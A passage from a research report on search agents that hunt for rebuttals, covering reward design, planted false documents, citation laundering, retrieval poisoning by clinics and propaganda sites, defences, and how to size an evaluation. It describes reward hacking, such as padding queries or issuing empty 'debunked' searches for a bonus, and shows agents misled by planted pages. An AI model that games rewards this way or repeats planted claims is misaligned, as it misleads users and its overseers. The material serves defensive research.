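A developer could adapt the method by treating the retraction notice as the document that settles the question. One altered collection would contain the notice, and another would omit it. A third would contain a baseless rebuttal of a sound paper, and there the agent should keep its original answer. EchoSpec's symmetrical wording would also be useful, because the same criticism could be justified in one collection and false in another. The agent would then have to check the evidence instead of learning to trust any page containing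 the word "debunked".

Neither project tested this. Both also used small models. Some larger current models already resist a user's wrong suggestion without extra training, so the gains might be smaller for them.

### Why not simply pay for disconfirming queries?

The most obvious reward for looking for rebuttals, a small bonus for each disconfirming query, would be easy to exploit. If a right answer earned 1 point and each such query earned 0.05, twenty queries would earn as much as a right answer, whatever they found. The easiest way to collect the bonus would be to add "debunked" to some words from the question and ignore the results.

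In *ReZero*, Dao and Le (2025) tried something close to this by rewarding a small model for every search after its first, provided that it finished with an answer in the required format. This condition stopped it from searching forever, but the answer didn't have to be right. Accuracy peaked at 46.9%, compared with 25% for a version without the reward, then fell to zero by step 450 of training. The other version also fell to zero, though only by step 700, so the reward can't fully explain the collapse. The test used only 32 passages from a single document collection.

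Reducing the reward for each additional retry limits the incentive to keep retrying. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives ReZero's reward for *n* retries as 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹. If γ were 0.5, the total would always stay below 2, but a first retry with an empty query would still add the full 1.

*SAAS* (2026) does the opposite and charges for unnecessary searches. When a question requires searching and the answer is right, the search reward is

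−α × max(0, N − N_min),

where N is the number of searches and N_min is the fewest that any right run needed for that question. Like AutoSearch's reward, this penalises an agent for checking an answer that is already right. A reward that only counts searches can't distinguish a useful check from an empty one, whichever way it points.

### Rewarding what a search changed

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, reward a query according to how much its results help the model predict the right answer:

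gain = log p(right answer | pages found) − average log p(right answer | random pages).

The random pages come from searches on other questions. If the right answer is one word, and the model gives it a probability of 40% with the real pages and 10% with the random ones, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. A search for "debunked" that returns irrelevant pages scores close to zero. A search that finds a retraction scores well if it makes the right answer more likely, and one that finds a false rebuttal of a sound claim scores below zero.

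Liang and colleagues found two ways this could go wrong. The model could avoid penalties for negative gains by never searching, so they reduced those penalties to a tenth. Every word of a successful query received the bonus, so the model could also earn more by writing needlessly long queries. To prevent this, they divided the bonus by the query's length. With these changes, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0% on seven benchmarks, 1.6 points more than the best method that rewarded only whole runs.

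Another approach rewards new evidence directly. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, labelled the passages needed for each training question and rewarded each search for the share of them it retrieved for the first time. *StepSearch* (2025) also rewards progress towards the needed documents, but subtracts a penalty for redundancy.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether credit for finding evidence should go to the whole run or to the query that found it. Rewarding only the final answer produced an average score of 51.25. Adding the evidence credit to the whole run raised the score to 52.64, and giving it to the query instead raised the score to 54.34. When they shuffled the credit among queries from different runs, the score fell to 52.22. A bonus for finding a rebuttal should therefore go to the query that found it. But the trained agent was no better at using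 the evidence it found, so an agent trained with such a bonus might still ignore the retractions it finds.

| Basis of the reward | An empty disconfirming search | A search that finds a real retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No direct reward | Pays if the agent then answers correctly |
| Number of extra searches | Full payment | The same payment |
| Confidence in the right answer | About zero | Pays if the right answer becomes more likely |
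| New labelled evidence | Zero or slightly negative | Pays once, if the notice is on the list |
| A judge's score for each turn | Depends on the judge | Probably high |

A reward based on the change in confidence can also give credit for a search that finds nothing. In the earlier invented example, the agent was 80% sure of its drafts, and a disconfirming search found rebuttals for 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Suppose the reward is the change, after the search, in the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the right verdict.

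| Outcome | Share of claims | Probability given to the right verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, no rebuttal found | 72% | 80% → 90% | +0.12 |
| False claim, rebuttal found | 12% | 20% → 60% | +1.10 |
| True claim, rebuttal found | 8% | 80% → 40% | −0.69 |
| False claim, no rebuttal found | 8% | 20% → 10% | −0.69 |

The average reward is about 0.11 per search. If the search found rebuttals for 40% of the true claims instead, the average would drop to 0.01, and the agent would learn to skip the search if there were even a tiny penalty for each one. A query that returned only unrelated pages would get no reward, however many negative words it contained.

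The adjustments in IG-Search would distort this. To reduce noise, IG-Search ignores gains and losses smaller than 0.5, which would remove the reward for the most common useful outcome, a thorough search that finds nothing against a true claim. Cutting the penalties to a tenth also favours risky searches. A search that is equally likely to change the score by +1 or −1 should earn nothing on average, but it would now earn 0.45. That could be dangerous for disconfirming queries, because some of the rebuttals they find are false or come from people trying to mislead the agent. Subtracting a small fixed amount for each search and keeping the penalties for score losses closer to full size would be safer, if a warm-start kept the agent from giving up on searching.

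## Can false or planted rebuttals mislead the agent?

An agent that learns to search for rebuttals will also find wrong ones. Many of these are honest mistakes. Suppose an agent's draft answer is that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) does not cause autism. Large studies have found no link, but campaigners have argued for one since the late 1990s. A search for "evidence that the MMR vaccine causes autism" could therefore return several pages that contradict the draft.

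Other disconfirming queries might be harmless here. The Lancet retracted the 1998 paper that had started the scare in 2010, so a search for official notices would find the retraction, which supports the draft. Searching for the draft's wording plus "debunked" might also return mostly pages that debunk the supposed link, because a search engine that matches words doesn't identify which claim "debunked" refers to.

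### Settled questions that look disputed

A wrong rebuttal can make an agent drop a right answer, or keep it but present a settled question as open, a mistake known as false balance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) lists false balance among the reasons people gave for disliking AI answers, and defines it as suggesting that both sides can be right when the evidence is asymmetric. Participants also disliked answers that ignored credible counterarguments. A good answer about the MMR vaccine could mention that some people still believe in a link to autism, as long as it makes clear that the evidence is against them. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong would not distinguish this answer from one that gives the right conclusion but presents the question as open.

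There is little direct evidence on how often AI answers show false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would soften their answers when the user sounded sceptical about science, and none moved towards false balance. One model, Llama, instead increased its use of phrases asserting a scientific consensus almost threefold, from 0.066 to 0.185 on the study's measure. Users who sounded concerned rather than sceptical had almost no effect.

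This is only partly reassuring for search agents, because the scepticism came from the user and not from search results. Llama's reaction would also be a poor way to handle rebuttals, because an agent that repeated its answer more firmly after every objection would gain nothing from looking for objections.

Models sometimes accept a wrong answer under pressure, as Nemotron did when a user insisted on one. Health questions may be especially difficult. Darwin Research's *Do AI chatbots pose risks for consumers and providers?* (2026) summarises an audit of five chatbots on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated about half of the answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. However, the researchers chose these topics partly because misinformation about them is common, and the summary doesn't show how many of the problems were false balance.

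An agent can protect itself by judging how well established a claim is before it searches. For example, an agent that is 99.9% sure of its draft might find a rebuttal. If such a rebuttal is six times as likely to turn up when a claim is false as when it is true, the agent's confidence should fall only to 99.4%, so it should not call the question open.

### One false document against many records

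An agent will find it harder to stay confident in the right answer when it has to piece that answer together from several sources and the wrong one appears in a single sentence. *DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks built around this situation. In one task, the agent must find the supplier whose safety certification was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. It can work out the answer, Brindle Components, by combining a vendor directory, certification entries and shipment records. A second set of records on payments and arrivals leads to the same answer, but no single document states it.

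The developers then added one document to the collection and changed nothing else. In this task, it was a short review in a trade publication that named a different supplier, Orison Fabrication, as meeting both conditions. The table shows averages over three runs. The last column gives the share of tasks that a model solved without the false document but answered with the planted name or value after it was added.

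| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Right answers replaced by the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |

The agents failed even though the true records were available to them. In a closer look at GPT-5.4, every run with the false document also retrieved at least one true record. But the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. In two of the three runs that the developers examined in detail, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

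*DRNOISE* includes a mathematical model that explains why evidence spread over several documents is so easy to override. Suppose that refuting the false answer takes *m* successful searches, and that the agent has a probability *s* of stopping before each one. Even if every search succeeds and the agent always answers correctly once it has the full refutation,

chance of giving the false answer = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

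If *s* is 20%, the agent gives the false answer 20% of the time when one search is enough and 67% of the time when it needs five. Allowing more searches makes no difference, because an agent that has stopped doesn't use them. The formula describes an idealised agent, and the developers did not estimate *s* for real ones.

A false document could also mislead GPT-5.4 without looking authoritative. The model replaced 84% of its right answers when the document was a trade review, 83% when it was an official audit report, and 54% when it was a hedged, anonymous forum post. This is a risk for disconfirming queries, which can easily return forum posts.

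However, the planted documents stated a rival answer rather than criticising one the agent had already reached. An agent that looks for rebuttals only after drafting its answer may be harder to mislead. GPT-5.4 got 91 of 100 tasks right when it was given all the records along with the false document, compared with 12 when it had to search. Having all the records isn't the same as having a finished draft, but the result suggests that an agent should gather its own evidence before it looks at objections.

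### A false article at the top of the results

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, tested how search agents respond when the first result is false. They generated four artificial webs containing thousands of linked articles on invented events, and made 43% of the sites unreliable. The agents could search and read without limit. They answered each of 587 questions ten times under ordinary conditions and ten times with a single false article at the top of the first search's results. This article contained specific, plausible details such as invented statistics and study names. Later searches worked normally.

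| Model | Accuracy, ordinary search | Accuracy, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 used about the same number of searches and page visits in both conditions (6.45 and 6.61 per question), so the conflict between the false article and the others did not make it investigate further. People who tried a small sample of the questions got 98% right with ordinary search and 93% with the false article first, so the task was manageable for a careful reader.

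The agents also stayed confident. Each stated its confidence with its answer, and Shah and Ozgur measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For GPT-5, this gap grew from 30 to 64 percentage points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 82% while it was right only 18% of the time. Neither users nor software that runs extra checks only when an agent seems unsure could have relied on a low confidence score as a warning.

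These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But the order of results also swayed Opus 5 in the earlier experiment, which suggests the weakness has not disappeared.

### Pages written for the agent to find

None of these experiments planted a rebuttal of a true claim and had an agent search for rebuttals. The closest is *ADMIT* (2025), which describes an attack on automated fact-checking systems. Planted passages misled the systems even when strong counter-evidence was present. A fact-checker that wrongly rejects a true claim because of such a passage has in effect accepted a planted rebuttal. But a fact-checker starts with a claim to check, whereas a search agent has to choose its own queries and decide when to stop.

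Companies and political campaigns can plant false rebuttals by writing pages for any query that agents are known to use. Few reliable writers have a reason to debunk a true claim, so a search for "X debunked" may hit a data void, where there are few other pages to outrank a planted one.

Many of the results for some health questions already come from businesses. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports on a test of six chatbots with questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" The researchers ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions. The commercial share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

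Another 17.3% of the commercial links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for people with autism that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics created pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. The researchers counted links, not errors, so their figures don't measure how often the chatbots repeated a clinic's claims.

The study shows how disconfirming queries could go wrong, although it did not test them. If an agent's draft says that stem cells are an unproven treatment for autism, the evidence against that draft consists largely of clinics' advertising. A search for rebuttals would find the clinics' pages promising that the treatment works, even if the clinics never anticipated such a search.

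Political groups also write for AI systems. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. About 70% repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. This is much worse than in NPR's test of foreign propaganda, probably because GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Orr Bueno's *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (2026) describes how a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank. The think tank published more than 100 reports without bylines in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

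Language models make it easy to produce pages that look like fact-checks. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined pages cited by AI search engines and rated all 28 from the fact-checking site factually.co as highly likely to be AI-written. This shows that AI systems already cite automated rebuttals, though being automated doesn't make their verdicts wrong.

### Copies that look like agreement

An adversary can also repeat one baseless rebuttal on several sites to make it look like a consensus. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner describes taking about twenty minutes to make an invented claim appear to come from two sources that agree.

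In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models notice when several pages depend on one weak source. They gave twelve models five pages about an invented claim, for example that Veramoor was founded in 1204. All five traced back to one anonymous forum post whose writer was guessing. If a model presented the claim as established fact, they counted this as citation laundering.

GPT-4o-mini laundered 96% of the 100 claims, and six other models laundered between 29% and 74%. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models laundered at most 5%. These five still accepted 79% to 100% of matching claims that had independent first-hand sources, so they were not simply cautious about everything.

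Some of the good results did not come from tracing sources. In a further test, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus clearly distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones. Claude Haiku and Sonnet laundered most of the claims with a shared origin. Earlier, they had apparently been reacting to the forum writer's admission of guessing, which anyone planting a false rebuttal would leave out.

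In another version, one of the five pages contained an editor's note stating that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source. Laundering then fell to 4% or less in all twelve models. A clear, genuine correction can therefore outweigh several repetitions of a claim if the agent reads it. But the notes in this test were all accurate. If models accept false notes just as readily, one planted "correction" could discredit a well-supported claim.

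Copies are common in ordinary news too. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Most came from news agencies, shared ownership or licensed content, so they involved no deception.

They also showed language models false claims about invented people, either in one report or in three identical reports from different outlets. With three reports instead of one, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none, so it was responding to the number of outlets, which is easy to fake. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after just one report.

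Rewording can make repetition more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims after three identical reports and 100% when the three reports were worded differently. In experiments on 1,635 controversial questions, Naphade (2026) similarly found that paraphrasing one argument can persuade a model more than adding independent support.

### Agents that never check are also vulnerable

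Never searching for rebuttals also carries a risk, because it leaves an agent open to planted claims. The false documents in *DRNOISE* and *The Synthetic Web* were planted claims, and they lowered accuracy by up to 88 points in agents that had not been told to look for counter-evidence.

A planted claim may also reach more users than a planted rebuttal, because the claim can appear in an ordinary search on the topic, while the rebuttal mainly reaches agents that look for one. If clinics dominate the first results on stem cells, the agent may need to search for evidence against the treatment to find out that it is unproven.

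When the agent's draft is true, the same search for rebuttals gives an adversary a second chance to mislead it. If an agent has already found good evidence about the MMR vaccine, believing a false rebuttal would make its answer worse. Whether searching for rebuttals makes manipulation easier or harder therefore depends on how often the agent's drafts rest on planted claims and how critically it reads the rebuttals.

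### Defences and what they assume

Developers can protect an agent in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that may not hold.

| Defence | Works only if | Tested in these studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Check registries and publishers' own pages | A publisher has issued a notice, and the agent reads the real one | Not against fake notices |
| Trace copies to one origin | The copies share text, names or links that a program can detect | Yes, with good results on plain copies |
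| Require a rebuttal to bring evidence | The agent can recognise bad evidence | Partly |
| Vary the wording of queries | The planted pages rank highly for only some wordings | Not against planted pages |

**Registries and official notices.** The agent should not accept that a paper has been retracted just because a web page says so. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a document's claimed source changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing confirms that claim. The agent should therefore look the paper up in a registry by its identifier, or go directly to the publisher's site rather than follow a link from the rebuttal. This would be a very good defence against invented retractions of scientific papers. It would not help with the stem-cell question, because nobody issues retractions of a clinic's advertising, and it can't confirm the many sound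 criticisms that never lead to a correction.

Metales and colleagues grouped near-identical articles and showed the model only one from each group. They tested this on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. Without the filter, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims, depending on the attack. Filtering reduced this to 9% for plain copies, 14% for reworded copies, and 34% for reworded copies with invented details. It also lowered acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama.

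In a test with 200 articles, comparing text alone linked none of the versions rewritten by three language models. The system caught rewrites by checking whether a later report contained any new names, but this method recognised only 17% of real news articles derived from the same source. It also can't detect outlets that agree to spread the same falsehood without copying each other.

An alternative is to keep all the pages but give related ones less weight. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a formula that multiplies the weight of each report by 1/(1 + ρ(*m* − 1)), where *m* is the number of reports with a shared origin and ρ measures how strongly they depend on each other. The group's combined weight is then

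*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1)).

Eight reports count as eight if they are independent (ρ = 0), as about 1.8 if ρ is 0.5, and as one if they are exact copies (ρ = 1). ρ is hard to estimate because an adversary will try to make copies look independent.

Telling the answering model about the copies may not be enough. GPT-4o-mini still laundered 22 of 30 claims when Jiao and colleagues gave it a full list of which page cited which, but none when they gave it a verdict on the sources instead. GPT-4o judged the sources correctly in 97 of 100 cases when asked directly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced this to three.

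*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where models give too much weight to several reports of the same trial. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that a general instruction to discount copies can also make models discount evidence that is not a copy. Developers would do better to add a separate step that checks where the evidence comes from and gives the model an explicit verdict.

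That step should not require several independent sources for every rebuttal. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a test that groups sources by where their evidence originated and requires at least two separate origins. This rule is sensible for a disputed news story, but every article about the vinegar trial's retraction goes back to one notice from BMJ Group, which is sufficient on its own.

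A filter based on agreement could make the same mistake. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares claims across documents and keeps a consistent set supported by several sources. If it can't find one, it ignores the search results and answers from the model's memory. In tests, this restored much of the accuracy lost to polluted documents. But if a paper had recently been retracted, the old articles would agree with each other and only the retraction notice would disagree. The model's memory might also predate the retraction.

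**Requiring evidence.** An agent could ignore any rebuttal that gives a verdict without evidence. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify what it found raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12 to 28 of 100 tasks. Two more specific instructions, which told the agent to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. The developers wrote these two with the attack in mind, so the model knew what to look for, and its scores don't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

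A planted rebuttal can also contain invented evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found that models correctly identified fabricated statistics 76% to 100% of the time when examining the methods in isolation. When the same models combined several sources, they gave similar estimates whether the statistics were fabricated or valid. An agent should therefore assess each rebuttal separately before weighing it against the rest of the evidence.

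Even accurate evidence can mislead. In *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), researchers planted documents that argued for one side of a debate. Human reviewers checked 252 of them and found every one clearly one-sided, although the sources supported all their verifiable claims. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), Yulin Zhang and colleagues misled search agents with true documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. For instance, a sound study showing that vinegar does not lower blood pressure would not rebut a claim about weight loss. The agent has to check both that a rebuttal is true and that it addresses the exact claim in its draft.

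If agents use many different queries, an adversary has to write pages for all of them. Swapping "debunked" for "disproved" would probably achieve little, since near-identical queries tend to return the same pages. The agent would do better to search for something specific, such as whether the researchers registered the trial or whether anyone has repeated it. Training can encourage this. EchoSpec taught agents to look for the primary source, which roughly halved the rate at which they gave in to echoes.

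Blocking known propaganda sites, as GDI suggests, could remove some planted pages before the agent sees them. But a list of known sites can't include one that appeared last week, like the fake think tank with its hundred reports. An agent that checks the evidence behind a rebuttal might still reject a false one from an unfamiliar site.

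## How would one test whether searching for rebuttals works?

Most tests of search agents compare the final answer with a reference answer, and some also check whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it. An agent can pass both checks with one-sided evidence. If it opens five pages that support a claim and skips five that oppose it, every citation may still be accurate. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* points out that scores on GAIA and BrowseComp don't reflect duplicated evidence or overlooked conflicts.

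### The evidence an agent reads and the evidence it could have read

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, propose a way to measure how one-sided a search was. For each question, they fix a pool of documents in advance and score each one from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). They then compare the pool's average score with the average score of the documents the agent opened.

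Suppose a pool contains ten documents about a diet drink, four supporting it (scored +1) and six opposing it (scored −1), so the pool average is −0.2. The search engine ranks the supporting documents higher, so at each step the agent has a 20% chance of opening each supporting document and a 3.3% chance of opening each opposing one. After five steps it will typically have opened four supporting documents and one opposing one. Their average is +0.6, which wrongly suggests that the pool favors the drink.

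Someone who knows the selection probabilities can correct for this by giving each opened document the weight

1 / (number of documents in the pool × chance of selecting this document).

A supporting document then has a weight of 1/(10 × 0.2) = 0.5, and an opposing one has a weight of 3. The corrected average is (4 × 0.5 − 1 × 3)/5 = −0.2, the same as the pool average. If the agent can stop early, each weight is also divided by the chance that the agent gets that far.

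The correction is right on average but can be far off in a single run. In this example, all five documents have a 33% chance of supporting the drink, and the corrected average is then +0.5. To reduce this noise, Xiao and colleagues start from a prediction of every document's score, made before the search. They use the weights only to correct the prediction errors on the documents the agent opened, and apply only part of that correction.

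The tests used a public agent, Open Deep Research, in 216 runs on 36 debatable claims, and two language models on 200 medical review questions. The documents in each pool were shown in different orders, including one with the supporting documents first and one with the opposing documents first. In the table, "error" is the estimate's average distance from the pool average, and "order effect" is how much the estimate changed between those two orders.

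| Estimate | Public agent: error | Public agent: order effect | Medical questions: error | Medical questions: order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.573 | 0.585 | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Prediction alone | 0.240 | 0 | 0.257 | 0 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.229 | 0.075 | 0.158 | 0.148 |

Compared with averaging the documents read, the correction reduced the error by 60.1% and the order effect by 87.2% for the public agent. On the medical questions, it reduced them by 9.2% and 39.4%. The medical result is better evidence for the method despite the smaller gain, because the corrected estimate was more accurate than either the prediction or the documents alone. With the public agent, the prediction alone did almost as well as the corrected estimate, so reading the documents added little.

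The method needs a known pool of documents and a record of every selection probability, which a live search engine doesn't provide. If the agent had no chance of reaching some documents, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. In a simulation where only 3.6% of the documents were reachable, the range always contained the right value, but on average it covered about 96% of the scale.

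The pool average can also differ from the truth. One retraction notice and three articles that repeat the vinegar trial's result would average +0.5 if weighted equally. Xiao and colleagues allow unequal weights, but someone has to decide in advance how much a retraction notice should count.

The correction also can't show whether disconfirming queries help because, when it works, it produces the same estimate from a neutral search and a disconfirming search of the same pool. Xiao and colleagues prove this. They also compared policies directly in 4,800 runs and found that the differences between corrected estimates were only weakly related to the measured effects of changing how the agent chose documents (correlations of 0.24 and 0.27). To learn what a disconfirming search does, a developer has to run it and an alternative on the same questions.

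### Four kinds of claim and four ways to continue

Such an experiment needs both true and false claims, with and without published objections.

| Kind of claim | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected false claim | A sound trial showed that vinegar takes off 6 to 8 kilograms | The agent finds the retraction and revises its answer |
| Uncorrected false claim | The same claim, in a copy of the web saved before September 2025 | The agent finds other evidence or abstains |
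| Disputed true claim | The MMR vaccine does not cause autism | The agent reads the rebuttals and keeps its answer |
| Undisputed true claim | Annick Bricaud received the 2018 Jerlov Award | The agent keeps its answer |

The vinegar claim has to be about what the trial showed, because the retraction does not settle what vinegar does. The earlier copy of the web would also contain some criticism of the trial, so the testers should record which uncorrected claims already had rebuttals.

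The agent first searches and drafts an answer as usual. The software saves the run at that point and continues it in four ways:

- **No further search:** the model reconsiders its draft using the pages it has already read.
- **Neutral:** the agent makes two more neutral searches.
- **Disconfirming:** the agent makes two disconfirming searches.
- **Mixed:** the agent makes one search of each kind.

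All four versions get the same number of model calls and the same allowance of text. The mixed version needs two searches, so the neutral and disconfirming versions also get two. Starting from the same draft removes differences that arose before the experiment, but the versions can still diverge afterwards. In the public-agent runs of Xiao and colleagues, each pair began with the same query, but 64% of pairs had different queries by the fourth search.

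### Why the neutral searches are indispensable

Suppose accuracy is 80% with no further search, 83% after two neutral searches and 84% after two disconfirming ones. Without testing neutral searches, a developer would attribute all four points to the disconfirming searches, when three came from searching more. CounterRefine's tests on SimpleQA did not include this comparison.

The effect of extra searching also varies too much to be estimated from another experiment. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims using small collections of relevant evidence. Methods that planned questions or decided whether to search again made two to nine times as many model calls as a method that searched once, but they were not consistently more accurate. In that setting, a neutral second search might not have improved accuracy at all.

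An experiment in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* shows how a matched control can change the interpretation of a result. The experiment gave agents a record of ten failed search steps and measured how often they switched to a better approach. Qwen3-Next switched 76.5 percentage points less often with this record than with no record. But an equally long record of neutral steps also reduced switching by 13 points, so the content of the failed steps accounted for 63.5 points of the drop.

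Answers could also differ between versions by chance. Hammer and co-workers asked AI tools each question about retracted papers twice. The second answer received a different grade from the first for 3% of the questions with ChatGPT 4 and 25% with the research tool Consensus. Running the neutral version twice would show how many answers change even when the search instructions stay the same.

### What to measure

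| Measure | Claims it applies to | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections found | Corrected false claims | Runs that open the correction |
| False claims caught | All false claims | Wrong drafts that the agent drops, and how many it replaces with the right answer |
| True claims wrongly doubted | All true claims | Right drafts that the agent drops or presents as an open question |
| Abstentions | All | Runs that decline to answer, counted separately from failed runs |
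| Cost | All | Searches, tokens and waiting time |
| Loss under planted rebuttals | True claims | Accuracy without a planted page minus accuracy with it |

A test should count corrections found separately from false claims caught, because an agent can read a correction and still fail to reject the claim. In one case from Pavlíček and colleagues, a model checked the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. It read a sentence that refuted the claim and wrote in its reasoning that the sentence did so, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The software found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

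This problem affected other claims too. In their single-search test, 34 claims that were clearly true or false were labeled "not enough information". The model had received complete evidence for 33 of them, but it abstained on 15 and the software overturned its verdict on the other 18. Better queries would not have fixed these 33 errors. Testers should therefore save the model's verdict before any software rule changes it, along with the search stages discussed earlier.

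Abstentions should be counted separately from wrong answers because models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* gave models passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. Gemma abstained in 58% of its responses and Nemotron in fewer than 1%. A score that treats abstentions as wrong answers can't show that searching for rebuttals led a model to abstain instead of giving a confident wrong answer.

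For longer reports, *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that penalises the use of retracted papers:

score = 1 − retracted papers cited without a warning / citations that support a claim.

(The denominator is at least 1.) A report with 20 supporting citations, one of them a retracted paper without a warning, would score 0.95. The score is easy to compute from public retraction records, but it measures little on questions where no relevant paper has been retracted. It also doesn't penalise an agent for rejecting sound papers, so it can't replace the count of true claims wrongly doubted.

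To measure manipulation, testers can plant a single false document, as in *DRNOISE*, but make it a baseless rebuttal of a true claim. One version could use predictable words such as "debunked" and another could avoid them. If the disconfirming searches lose much more accuracy than the neutral ones only when the page contains "debunked", varying the queries might be a good defence.

Testers should report results separately for each kind of claim, because an overall score depends on the proportion of each kind in the test. Suppose an agent catches 20 percentage points more of the corrected false claims with disconfirming searches than with neutral ones, but also wrongly rejects 5 points more of the disputed true claims and does equally well on the other two kinds. If the test has equal numbers of all four kinds, overall accuracy rises by (20 − 5)/4 = 3.75 points.

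Now suppose that 80% of an agent's drafts are true and half of those are disputed. If 21.5% of the false drafts have a correction, as in the PubPeer figures, corrected false claims make up only 4.3% of all drafts. The disconfirming searches raise overall accuracy by 0.9 points on these claims and lower it by 2 points on the disputed true ones, a net loss of about 1.1 points. A benchmark made up mostly of retracted papers would not show this loss.

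### How many questions would it take?

The difference between neutral and disconfirming searches may be small, so the experiment has to be large. Both versions of the agent answer every question, but *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that only the questions that exactly one version gets right help show which is better.

Let *p* be the share of questions that only one version gets right, and *d* the net gain in accuracy. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of questions, which in this notation is

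N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p* − *d*²) / *d*².

The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real gain of size *d* 80% of the time.

Suppose the disconfirming searches correct 3% of the answers and make another 2% wrong. Then *p* is 0.05, *d* is 0.01, and the experiment needs about 3,900 questions. About 117 answers would improve and 78 would get worse, so the conclusion would depend on those 195 questions.

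| Answers that change between right and wrong | Net gain of 1 point | Net gain of 2 points | Net gain of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 480 |

Doubling the net gain cuts the number of questions needed to detect it by about three quarters. Random changes in both directions increase the number needed. Answering each question several times can reduce this noise, and the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) allows for such repeats. With 300 questions and 5% of answers changing, an experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 3.6 points or more.

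The 3,900 questions must also be reasonably independent. If they came in groups of four about the same paper, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the usual adjustment would multiply the number needed by 1.9, to about 7,400. Comparing all six pairs of versions, with a strict correction for multiple tests, would raise the original 3,900 to about 6,000. Choosing the comparison between neutral and disconfirming searches as the main one in advance would be better.

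Sample-size calculators can also mislead. In Kotawala's example, the experiment needed 1,028 questions, but three of five common formulas and tools led to 515, about half, when the user applied a familiar adjustment for paired data.

The test doesn't need equal numbers of the four kinds of claim. If disconfirming searches changed 20% of the answers on corrected false claims, with a net gain of 10 percentage points, about 150 such claims would be enough to detect the gain. Detecting a two-point increase in wrongly doubted true claims, with 5% of the answers changing, would take about 970 disputed true claims. Most of the effort should therefore go into true claims.

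Most of the work in this test would be finding and checking thousands of claims. For 3,900 questions, the three versions that search would make 23,400 extra searches, which would cost $234 at one cent each. The text that the models read would cost more than the searches.

### Frozen collections or the live web?

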